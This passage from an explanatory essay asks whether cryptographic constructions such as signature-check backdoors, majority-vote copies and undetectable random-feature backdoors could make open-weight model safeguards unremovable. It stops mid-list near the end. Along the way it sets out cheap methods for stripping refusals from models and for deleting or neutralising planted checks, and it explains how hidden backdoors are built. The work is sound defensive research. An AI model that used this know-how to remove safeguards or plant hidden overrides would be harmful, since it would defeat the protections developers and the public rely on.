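# Could cryptographic or obfuscation-style constructions give AI models cheap safeguards that cannot be removed?

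## What would a cheap, unremovable safeguard be, and why look to cryptography for one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama family, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually build in safeguards, which are parts or properties of a model that make it decline or fail at harmful tasks. The most common safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also put filters around it and monitor what customers do. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves.

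Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, can remove refusals in much the same way it added them, and it usually costs far less than the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and the UK AI Security Institute describes the removal as quick and cheap.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to comply with harmful requests took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) for each of three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. By comparison, it lists 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours for other developers' instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant. That is roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much, though the ratio is loose because the two sets of figures come from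 different chips. It also leaves out pretraining, which takes far more computing than any other stage, so the full gap between unlocking a model and building one is wider. In earlier work, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

An attacker can remove a model's safeguards without making it worse at other tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its own gpt-oss model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up.

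### The entanglement argument

Results like these suggest a general lesson, which runs in three steps.

1. If a safeguard is separable, meaning that someone can cut it out while the rest of the model works as before, then an attacker can remove it cheaply.
2. So a safeguard that resists removal has to be entangled with the model's abilities, in such a way that damage to the safeguard damages them too.
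3. Entanglement costs capability, because weights that have to carry the safeguard as well do their ordinary work less well.

It follows that nobody can have a safeguard that is both free and hard to remove. This conclusion is the claim under test.

Decent evidence links separability to easy removal. Besides gpt-oss, one example is abliteration, an edit that takes little compute and suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing while the model runs. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that the edit easily neutralised safety training that relied on a single signal. Models withstood the edit better when their developers had combined filtered data, rephrased data, tags and refusals, which spread the safety cues across many internal features. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026)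 proposes designing models so that their capability depends on the same internal routes as the constraints on it, though it presents this as a theory to test rather than a finished proof.

Some defences deliberately try to entangle a model's safeguards with its capabilities. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call them self-destruction defences. One of them, SEAM, shapes the model so that a training step which improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. This damage is supposed to occur only when someone attacks the model, so honest users should lose nothing. If that worked, it would undercut the third step, because only attackers would lose capability. Zloczower and colleagues tested two defences of this type and four of other types, and found that they mostly just delayed attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems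 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that defences which do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to cause major losses in knowledge and fluency. The third step therefore describes a pattern in current methods, but nothing so far shows that it must hold for every method.

Backdoors and fingerprints look like counterexamples of a different sort. A backdoor is a planted mechanism that changes a model's output only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a network that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "deny", but approves anyone who knows a secret way to adjust the figures slightly. The secret needed to produce such inputs is the backdoor key. A model fingerprint is a secret set of prompts and expected answers that an owner plants in a model to recognise copies. For example, the owner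 might train a model to answer ten nonsensical questions with ten fixed phrases, then put the same questions to a product suspected of being a copy. A fingerprint is one kind of model watermark, which is a mark in a model or program that the owner can later detect with a key.

These mechanisms should barely reduce capability, since they are meant to leave behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged, and researchers report that some of them are persistent, meaning that ordinary training by gradient descent does not change them. If the reports are right, the problem is in the first step of the argument, which assumes that if a mechanism can be removed, an attacker can find out how with little computation. A backdoored model does have a clean twin, the model as it stood before anyone planted the backdoor, so a clean way to remove the backdoor exists, but the attacker still has to find it. Cryptography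 is largely the study of problems where a solution exists but takes too much computation to find.

### Removal as a game

A safeguard is unremovable here if a specified attacker cannot disable it for much less than the cost of building an equally capable model without it. Persistence, meaning that the safeguard survives further training, is a weaker property because attackers can do more than train. In the game this definition describes, the defender moves once, before release. The attacker then studies the published weights and chooses every later step, including how long to continue the attack, a point Zloczower and colleagues stress. Four settings define the rest of the game.

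Whether an attacker can remove a safeguard depends partly on whether they know how it works in general, its key if it has one, and which inputs it acts on. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who understands the principles behind the defence. Knowledge of the affected inputs gets less attention but may matter more. Someone who wants help with a weapon knows which requests the model refuses and can collect them and train the model on them, whereas someone who suspects a backdoor doesn't know which inputs trigger it.

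An attacker's most obvious options are to query the model and to fine-tune it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds steering (changing the model's internal activations as it runs), editing weights directly, pruning (deleting some weights), quantization (rounding weights to fewer digits), merging the model with another, and distillation (training a new model on the original's outputs). It reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of attacks. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and wrap the model in code that intercepts its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that most studies of tamper resistance test only fine-tuning, which matters a good deal for hidden mechanisms. Distillation, for example, copies what a model does on the inputs the distiller chooses. A mechanism that stays inactive on all of those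 inputs has no obvious way to transfer to the new model.

The third consideration is the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and note that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker who can train an equal model from scratch has no need to remove safeguards. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes attackers who can afford to retrain or distil, and Feng and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can fine-tune but cannot repeat the later stages of training. Between these extremes, a small change in budget can overturn a result. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, and all 72 defended models became more harmful than at release after three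 passes of further training on 9,000 harmful examples.

Finally, an attack should count as successful only if it leaves the model's abilities largely intact, because it is easy to make a model produce harmful output by breaking it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack only if compliance with unsafe requests rises while the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than a tenth. Under that rule, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 open-weight models tested, including five with added defences.

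Two of the attacks that Feng and colleagues ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each raised the share of harmful answers on a standard set of prompts from under 6% to over 66%. One trained the model to imitate example answers at a high learning rate, and the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 57.2 to 41.6, a relative loss of 27%. The other used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for compliance), and the score fell only to 55.9, a loss of about 2%. Under the rule in *TamperBench*, the imitation attack fails and the reinforcement attack succeeds, whereas a test of harmfulness alone would count both as successes. By the corresponding standard, an attack on a backdoor or fingerprint succeeds if the key no longer has any effect and the model is still useful.

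The four studies fill in the settings differently, and a claim of robustness from one does not carry over to another without checking.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Weights and the principle of the defence | Fine-tunes by imitation or by reinforcement learning | Enough to fine-tune, too little to redo post-training | Harmful answers with reasoning intact |
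| Hossain and colleagues | Weights and internal activations | Nine kinds of tampering | 40 trial configurations per attack and model | More harmful, with at most a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Weights | One fine-tuning attack, continued | Three passes over the data | Harmful and still capable |
| Rosati and colleagues | Weights and, in the adversarial case, the method | Trains the model, or first rewrites its weights | Too little to retrain or distil | Fast harmful training with original performance intact |

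In none of these games does the defender hold a secret. Whatever the defender knows about the safeguard, a patient attacker can learn.

### Three kinds of cost

"Cheap" also needs defining. The entanglement argument concerns capability cost, which is how much a safeguard reduces performance on legitimate tasks. A safeguard can also require extra computation, either once when the developer builds it or every time the model runs. And it can restrict people's freedom to modify the model, a freedom that is much of the reason they want open weights.

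A safeguard can preserve a model's capabilities and take little computation, yet still limit what users can do with the model. SpecDef, an algorithm from Rosati and colleagues, rewrites a few layers of a network so that the outputs stay the same but gradient descent makes almost no headway. Applying it to ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss took under 15 seconds. However, it slows benign fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, and an informed attacker can restore fast training by accepting a proportionate increase in the model's size. This weakness is what we would expect from the entanglement argument, since SpecDef is so separate from the model's capabilities.

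The same method bears on a rival approach, keeping dangerous material out of the training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text related to biological weapons out of pretraining and produced models that resisted fine-tuning for longer than models with added safeguards, with little or no loss on general benchmarks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that this apparent resistance can be easily reproduced in an unfiltered model by changing its parameterisation, the numbers used to express the model. If so, slow fine-tuning is on its own poor evidence that information has been removed from the model or that anything in it has become entangled.

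Other proposals openly require more computation or restrict what users can do with a model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) discusses distributing models in a form that people can run on their own machines but cannot practically fine-tune or edit. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted, would let a developer publish an encrypted model and keep control over which inputs it accepts. Casper and colleagues put the practical limit of existing homomorphic encryption systems at tens of millions of parameters, a hundredth or less of the size of the small models in the experiments above. A safeguard that does not reduce capability but multiplies the running cost a thousandfold would refute the entanglement argument as stated, but it would be too expensive to be useful.

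### What cryptography supplies

Modern cryptography rests on computational hardness, meaning that some problems have answers that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find. For example, a computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover those primes from their product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist. Cryptographers assume that none does, and then prove that breaking a particular scheme would mean solving the hard problem. Tamper-resistance researchers have few proofs of this kind and mostly report that the attacks they tried did not work.

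Digital signatures rely on computational hardness. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. A phone can therefore check that its maker signed an update before installing it. The phone contains everything needed for the check, yet a thief who takes it apart still can't sign his own update. According to Quanta Magazine, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir used this principle to build a backdoor into a neural network, which behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature.

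Two distributions are indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell samples of one from samples of the other. A heavily loaded die fails this standard, because a few hundred rolls are enough to tell it from a fair one. Cryptographers can construct pairs of distributions that differ in a way that matters but that no efficient test is known to tell apart. Quanta Magazine describes an example that researchers call "Gaussian pancakes", a cloud of random points in many dimensions that looks like an ordinary round cloud except from one secret direction, where the points fall into stripes. Anyone who knows the direction can see the stripes at once. Similarly, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from a clean one. It is black-box undetectable if the tester sees only outputs, and white-box undetectable, a much stronger property, if the tester also sees the weights.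 Only the white-box version matters much for open-weight models.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, applies the idea to programs by scrambling them so that the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour cannot feasibly be told apart. For example, a program that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1, padded to the same length, give the same output on every input. If someone scrambles one of them with iO, the recipient can run the result but cannot feasibly work out which of the two it came from. The scrambled program reveals nothing about how its author wrote it beyond what every other program of that size and behaviour would also reveal, but this does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. iO could be useful for a safeguard because an attacker who cannot tell how the check and the useful computation fit together may not be able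 to see where to separate them.

These tools are relevant to the removal game because they rely on a secret key. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An open-weight release is close to that situation. The developer publishes the weights and may as well publish the method, so the attacker can rerun every step the developer took except those that used the key.

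The defender then has an advantage that fine-tuning defences have not provided. A key of 128 random bits is trivial to generate and has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a full search at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the defender. Under SpecDef, by contrast, the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

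All of this protects against an attacker who has to find the hidden mechanism, but an attacker who only wants to remove it may not need to find it. Zamir himself, in Quanta Magazine, compares scrubbing a network for possible backdoors to using hand sanitizer, which works whether or not one's hands are dirty. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the general point that undetectable does not imply unremovable. He leaves open how to define a backdoor that cannot be removed without making the model less capable. Unlike a backdoor, a refusal has to act on requests the attacker already has, so a safeguard built from these tools would need its secret to be something other than the list of inputs it responds to.

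## Can a mechanism be added to a network at no cost and survive further training?

There is a proof that it can, for one kind of mechanism and one kind of training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to add a hidden override to any classifier without reducing its accuracy, and argued that further training by gradient descent would leave the override in place. They meant this as a warning, and gave the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier and cannot test whether the firm kept control over the decisions. Open-weight safeguards reverse the roles, because the developer plants the mechanism and the attacker tests the model.

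### A signature check beside the classifier

Take a classifier h that gives an answer h(x) for each input x. The construction treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature on that message. Next to the classifier sits a small added circuit that contains the public verification key and checks the signature. The combined model, h̃, works as follows:

- if the signature is valid, h̃(x) is the answer written in the signed message;
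- otherwise, h̃(x) = h(x).

The backdoor key is the private signing key. Its holder can take any input, choose the answer they want and write a matching signature into the input. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 places in the input, so the input must be longer than that and tolerate small changes in those places. A photograph has much more room for this than a short typed question, because nobody notices a change in the last bit of a pixel's brightness.

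Adding the mechanism has a negligible effect on accuracy. The two models, h and h̃, can differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so their accuracies differ by at most p, the probability that a test input carries one. If p were as high as one in a million, anyone could find a valid signature without the private key by drawing a few million inputs and running the public check on each. But forging a signature is infeasible if the scheme is secure, so p must be negligibly small. This holds for any source of test inputs that someone without the key can generate efficiently, which includes every benchmark and every ordinary user.

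This guarantee is stronger than black-box undetectability. An attacker who has the full weights, including the verification key, still cannot find an input on which h̃ and h disagree. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, and any one-way function (a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert) is enough to build one.

The check has its own weights, so the third step of the entanglement argument, that weights carrying a safeguard perform their ordinary function less well, doesn't apply. The check does add some computation, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can run in parallel without making the network deeper, unless the original network is very shallow. With one family of signature schemes, the check needs only four layers.

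The construction is also non-replicable, which means that seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also ask the key holder to backdoor as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker is no better than the first, up to a negligible difference, at slightly altering a new input so that the model's answer changes. The construction meets this definition because of a standard property of signatures, which is that someone who has collected many signed messages still cannot forge a signature on a new one.

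Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler override that responds to a checksum, a fixed arithmetic condition on the input. Like the signature-based override, it has almost no effect on accuracy, but anyone who reads the condition in the network or collects enough examples can learn to satisfy it. By contrast, being able to check a signature doesn't let someone produce one. An owner who wants to prove that a model is theirs can therefore show an auditor some signed inputs without enabling the auditor to make more.

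### Why training leaves the check alone

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps. Write w for the list of all the weights and ℓ(w) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on the training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. One step of training replaces w with

w − η∇ℓ(w),

where η is the learning rate. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for the loss ℓ if ∇ℓ(w) = 0. The step then has length zero and the weights stay as they were. The next step starts from the same weights, so it has length zero too, and so on for as long as anyone cares to continue.

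The weights inside the signature check have zero gradient because the check rejects every training example, since nobody without the private key can put a validly signed input into the training data. Suppose the check's final unit is a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), and z is −1 whenever the signature is invalid. Slightly changing a weight inside the check might move z to −0.99, but the output would still be 0. The gradient is therefore exactly zero and does not move the weight.

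If the check's final unit were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, each step of fine-tuning could shift the check a little, because the sigmoid's slope is about 0.2 at z = −1. This is a minor restriction, since the designer of the check can choose its final unit.

Meanwhile, the rest of the model trains normally. A customer could fine-tune the classifier for a new purpose, and signed inputs would still work afterwards. This is unusual among the methods described so far. SpecDef, for example, resists harmful fine-tuning by slowing down all fine-tuning, whereas the signature check lets honest users modify everything else.

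Weight decay is one of two gaps in the argument that an attacker could use. Many training runs include it, and it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, even if the weight has no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight with no gradient loses about 1% of its size over 10,000 steps. A check that tolerates small changes in its weights would survive that, but an attacker could raise the decay setting. Gradients would then push the useful weights back towards their old values, while the idle weights in the check would keep shrinking.

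The other weakness is that a signed input could leak. That input activates the ReLU, so the slope is no longer zero and an attacker can train the model to give the ordinary answer instead. Non-replicability doesn't prevent this, because one working example may be enough to train the override away even if it doesn't help the attacker make another.

### Three copies and a vote

Goldwasser and colleagues go on to prove a much more general result, which has nothing to do with signatures or backdoors. Let N be any neural network, with size |N| and depth d. Then there is a network N′ such that:

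- N′(x) = N(x) for every input x;
- N′ has size O(|N|), meaning at most a constant multiple of |N|, and depth d + 1;
- N′ is persistent for every loss.

Building N′ from N takes time proportional to the size of N. If N is a model that refuses harmful requests, gradient descent cannot remove the refusals from N′, because it cannot change N′ at all.

The proof is short. Suppose that N outputs a single bit, 0 or 1. Make three copies, N₁, N₂ and N₃, feed all of them the same input, and add one output unit that takes a majority vote. The unit outputs 1 if

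1·N₁(x) + 1·N₂(x) + 1·N₃(x) ≥ 3/2

and 0 otherwise. The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and N′ computes the same function as N. It remains to show that no single weight affects the output.

1. Take a weight inside one of the copies, and change it by any amount. Only that copy's output can change. If the sum was 3 it is now at least 2, and if it was 0 it is now at most 1, so the vote comes out the same.
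2. Take the threshold of the output unit. Since the sum is always 0 or 3, any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result as 3/2.
3. Take one of the three coefficients in the vote and change it from 1 to c. When all copies output 0, the sum is still 0. When they all output 1, the sum is 2 + c, which stays above 3/2 as long as c is greater than −1/2.

So for every input, a small change to any one weight doesn't change the output. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero, and by the chain rule, so is the gradient of any loss computed only from the outputs. This doesn't cover a loss that depends directly on the weights, such as a penalty on their size. The argument extends to a network with many output bits if one vote is added for each bit.

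The proof uses simple error correction. If one of the three copies is damaged, the two intact copies outvote it. This protects against changes to one weight at a time, which is enough against gradient descent because each component of a gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone. It doesn't protect against someone who changes the same weight in all three copies, and quantization, pruning and abliteration all change many weights at once.

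For a model with 7 billion parameters, the theorem gives an N′ with about 21 billion. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the file grows from 14 to 42 gigabytes, and every answer takes about three times as much computation. N′ is exactly as capable as the original, but nobody can fine-tune it by ordinary means for any purpose, which most people who download open weights would consider a serious drawback.

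An attacker can undo all of this in minutes. The published file has to describe how the network is connected, or nobody could run it. The description shows three branches of 7 billion parameters each, leading to a vote. The attacker can delete two branches and the vote, which leaves the original 7-billion-parameter model. This model gives the same answers as before, runs three times as fast and trains normally. The attacker can then remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which took Feng and colleagues less than two GPU-hours for models of about this size.

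Making the copies look different, for instance by reordering the units inside each one, wouldn't help the defender. An attacker can cut the network just before the vote and test whether a single branch works alone, without needing to recognise the branches as copies.

The tripled network therefore falls far short of the definition of unremovable used here. Removing the mechanism takes almost no effort compared with building an equal model, and it leaves the attacker with a model that needs less compute to run than the one they downloaded.

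### How much the theorem owes to hard thresholds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the theorem for networks of perceptrons, units that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron's output is constant except where it jumps at the threshold, so the network's output has zero slope with respect to its weights almost everywhere, even without the extra copies. The vote is needed only for the rare cases in which a unit's weighted sum exactly equals its threshold and a tiny change could flip the unit's output.

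So the theorem mostly describes networks that plain gradient descent couldn't train. This is one reason modern networks use units with a slope. For the same reason, developers train language models on the probabilities the models assign to each possible next word, not on the word finally chosen. The chosen word usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it doesn't show gradient descent which way to adjust the weight.

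The proof would also work for three copies of a modern network that isn't built entirely from perceptrons, provided that each copy rounds its final output to bits before the vote. But the protection would then come entirely from the rounding and the vote, and an attacker can replace both.

Suppose the attacker replaces the vote with an average of the three outputs, taken before rounding. Each copy now contributes a third of the output, so each weight's gradient is a third of what it was in the original model. The copies start out identical and move together. At the same learning rate, one small step therefore changes the output by a third as much as in the original model (3 copies × 1/3 the weight change × 1/3 the contribution to the output). The vote made the network completely immune to training, but the average only slows training threefold, and the attacker can make up for that by tripling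 the learning rate.

The attacker could even keep a majority vote by training through a differentiable substitute and restoring the hard vote afterwards. *∂𝔹 nets* (2023) describes such a substitute, built around the middle value of the sorted inputs, and proves that it gives the exact majority once all the values are rounded to bits.

Hard thresholds matter for the signature check too, because the security of a signature scheme is defined for strings of bits. Shamir, in a talk called *Deep Neural Cryptography*, points out that the 2022 construction considers only inputs made of zeros and ones. (Goldwasser and colleagues mention an extension to real numbers, which reads a bit from the sign of each number.) A perceptron can turn any number into exactly 0 or 1, but a network of ReLUs can't do this for every number, because its output changes along ramps rather than in jumps, and a number partway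 up a ramp comes out between 0 and 1.

Shamir's simplest example shows how much real-number inputs can help an attacker. A circuit outputs 1 for one secret string of n bits and 0 for every other string. An attacker who can enter only bits has to try up to 2ⁿ strings. If the circuit is a single ReLU, an attacker who can enter any real number needs only n attempts. In each attempt, they set every position to 0.5, add a large number to one position, and learn that position's secret bit from whether the output becomes positive.

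Researchers have published attacks that apply the same idea to real ciphers. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same name, broke the natural ReLU version of AES-128, a standard encryption method, with a 100% success rate in their experiments. They also give a repair that adds a fixed number of layers and a modest number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. It forces the output to zero whenever an input value is too far from both 0 and 1. Shamir says that, for a signature check, the repair guarantees that anyone who can find a real-valued fake signature could also forge a proper binary one.

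Even this guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered the full 128-bit key from the repaired AES-128 network with 128 queries, using an input value that the repair fails to round to 0 or 1. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, so higher precision does not prevent the attack. Clamping the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 does, but they leave open whether the whole construction can be proven secure on real hardware.

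These attacks recover secret keys from ciphers, and a signature check contains no secret key. However, an attacker might pass the check with a fake signature made of numbers that don't represent bits. Anyone with the weights can try this, even on a language model that normally accepts only text, by feeding numbers directly into the first layer. A single success would give them an input that activates the override, and therefore a gradient for training the override away. Ordinary users don't send such inputs, so the model's accuracy for them is unaffected. But a proof that assumes the inputs are bits doesn't automatically cover the ReLU network that a developer would release.

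### Watermarks, logins and leak tracing

The same check can serve a model's owner. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached signature checks to ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and tested it on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories).

The first test used the check as a backdoor. On images with a message and signature embedded in the wrong place, the model with the check had the same accuracy as the clean model, 92.29% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. With a valid signature in the right place, accuracy fell to about 1%, as intended. The proof predicts the matching accuracy, because the check doesn't change the classifier's own weights.

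They then built three tools for owners:

- For the watermark, they gave 100 images of handwritten digits deliberately wrong labels. The model produces those labels only when a valid signature comes with the image, so an auditor who holds the signatures can identify the model.
- For user authentication, the model gives its real answers only to someone who supplies a valid secret key, and scrambles them for everyone else. This is an early form of using a signature check as a lock on capability.
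- For leak tracing, they simulated 100 users, each with a copy of the model that has its own set of wrong labels. If a copy turns up somewhere it shouldn't, the owner can see whose labels it produces.

| Use | What the accuracy measures | CIFAR-10, right key | CIFAR-10, wrong key | ImageNet, right key | ImageNet, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Agreement with the planted labels | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
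| Authentication | Correct answers on the normal task | 92.26% | 9.91% | 80.11% | 0.09% |
| Leak tracing | Agreement with one user's labels | 100% | 10.04% on average, 23% at most | 100% | 0.10% on average, 2% at most |

The results for the right and wrong keys are far apart in all three cases. The authentication figures for a wrong key are about what random guessing would give, 10% for 10 categories and 0.1% for 1,000. For leak tracing, "wrong key" means comparing a copy with a different user's labels. The largest accidental match was 23%, compared with 100% for the right user.

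In the backdoor test, extracting and decoding the message and signature from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary run of the classifier. That figure comes from the smallest model timed, using a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, whose 2,420-byte signatures don't fit into a CIFAR-10 image. The relative overhead was smaller for larger classifiers. A check of fixed size would presumably add very little overhead to a language model with billions of parameters, but Ngo and colleagues did not test one.

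Ngo and colleagues also offer a proof that the watermark persists under any modification of the classifier. The proof allows any change to the classifier's weights but assumes that the signature verifier stays the same. The result then follows almost automatically, because the verifier never uses those weights. The proof covers a thief who fine-tunes the classifier and overlooks the separate verifier block, but not an attacker who deletes that block.

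The paper states that all three tools require other people to have only black-box access. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the threats it describes. In the watermarking scenario, a thief obtains the model through malware or an insider, and would presumably have the file itself. In leak tracing, the owner gives each user a copy. The authentication scheme is even more exposed, because the classifier works out the correct answer before the check decides whether to scramble it, so anyone who controls the code can read the answer first.

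An attacker can defeat the watermark through distillation, without opening the file. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The attacker's queries carry no valid signatures, so they never activate the mark. The suggested remedies are to limit the number of queries or require authentication, and both depend on the owner running the model on a server. With open weights, the attacker can make as many queries as their hardware allows.

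Their version of the backdoor can also be disabled without changing the weights. One wrong pixel is enough to stop it from activating. Since the signature is stored in the least significant bits of the pixels, a user who overwrites those bits in every image before passing it to the model would disable the mechanism without visibly changing the images.

### What an attacker can cut out

The work on signature checks therefore shows that a mechanism can be added to an open-weight model without reducing its capabilities, and that the mechanism can be unaffected by plain gradient descent. Neither result limits what an attacker can do by editing the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, and say they made no effort to hide the signature scheme from a person reading the weights. One variant uses signature schemes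 whose checks look more like naturally trained networks, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

The proof of non-replicability contains a removal attack, though the paper doesn't present it as one. In one step, an attacker generates a new pair of keys and replaces the verification key inside the model with their own. The edited model still gives its usual answers to everyone else, but the original owner's signatures no longer work. In the removal game, the attacker therefore wins by overwriting one key. Quanta Magazine notes that someone who opens up the model still couldn't reverse-engineer the backdoor. That protects the owner's exclusive use of the mechanism, but a safeguard has to keep working after an attacker tries to remove it.

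The signature check is thus a separable mechanism, and the first step of the entanglement argument holds for it, because anyone who can find the check can remove it cleanly with little effort. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extends the cryptographic approach to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It reports a backdoor that testers cannot trigger even with full access to the weights and that withstood leading mitigation methods, though it is not completely undetectable to someone who inspects the weights. Making the mechanism harder to find requires white-box undetectable constructions, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes as a built-in proof of who trained a model.

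## Does hiding a mechanism in the weights protect it from removal?

An attacker can delete a signature check, or two of three identical copies of a network, because both stand out in the published file. A natural response is to make the altered weights look just like ordinary weights, so that the attacker has no block to cut out. White-box undetectability means that even a tester who reads the weights can't tell the two apart.

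A proof of undetectability needs a definition of clean weights. Nobody has one for a trained network, because nobody can write down how probable each outcome of a long training run is. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 paper by using networks whose first layer is set at random and never trained.

### Secrets in random numbers

In a random-feature model, the developer sets the first layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only a simple rule that combines the layer's outputs. For an input x with d coordinates, unit i has a weight vector gᵢ drawn from the standard normal distribution N(0, I_d), so each coordinate of gᵢ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit takes the dot product of gᵢ and x and applies a fixed function to the result.

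In one version of the construction, a developer who wants a backdoor draws the weights from a slightly different distribution:

gᵢ ~ N(0, I_d + θννᵀ).

Here ν, the backdoor key, is a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. The variance is 1 in every direction perpendicular to ν, but 1 + θ along ν. Ordinary inputs have no particular alignment with ν, so for them the change looks like noise. An input shifted along ν picks up the extra variance, so the units respond more strongly, which can push the answer across the decision threshold.

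Anyone who knows ν can measure the spread of the weights along it and see the difference. Anyone who doesn't has to solve a problem called sparse PCA, which means detecting extra variance along an unknown sparse direction. Researchers believe this is infeasible, because a fast method would also solve the planted clique problem. (Imagine a huge random network of acquaintances in which someone has hidden a group who all know each other. If the group is smaller than the square root of the number of people, no known efficient method can tell that it is there.)

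The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that a tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible by cryptographers' standards.

The 2022 paper also has a version based on the Gaussian pancakes described earlier, but its key gives the holder no special power over the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model more strongly than the key does. A safeguard or ownership mark built on that key would therefore be useless. The finding doesn't refute the undetectability proof, which shows only that nobody can see the key. Aaronson also mentions technical issues with the 2022 paper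 and thinks it needs further work.

Someone without the backdoor key can outperform the key holder because neural networks are easy to fool in general. Anyone with the weights can search for a small change to an input that flips the answer, and a backdoor key is useful only if it does better than that search.

### A key that beats every efficient attacker

In the same 2026 paper, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa build a backdoor whose key is provably better than anything an efficient attacker could find. Their model has the form M(x) = g(Ax), where A is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and g stands for all the later layers. The key z is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and A almost cancels it: Az ≈ 0. For every input x, therefore,

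A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the model gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. An ordinary backdoor changes the model's answer to an input that has hardly changed. This one does the reverse and lets its owner change an input without changing the output.

They define the strength of the backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve for any two different inputs. The denominator is the largest gap that the key ever leaves. In the pancake version of the 2022 construction, the corresponding ratio is below 1. Here the proof gives two bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

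- the total variation distance between altered and clean models is at most √(m/n);
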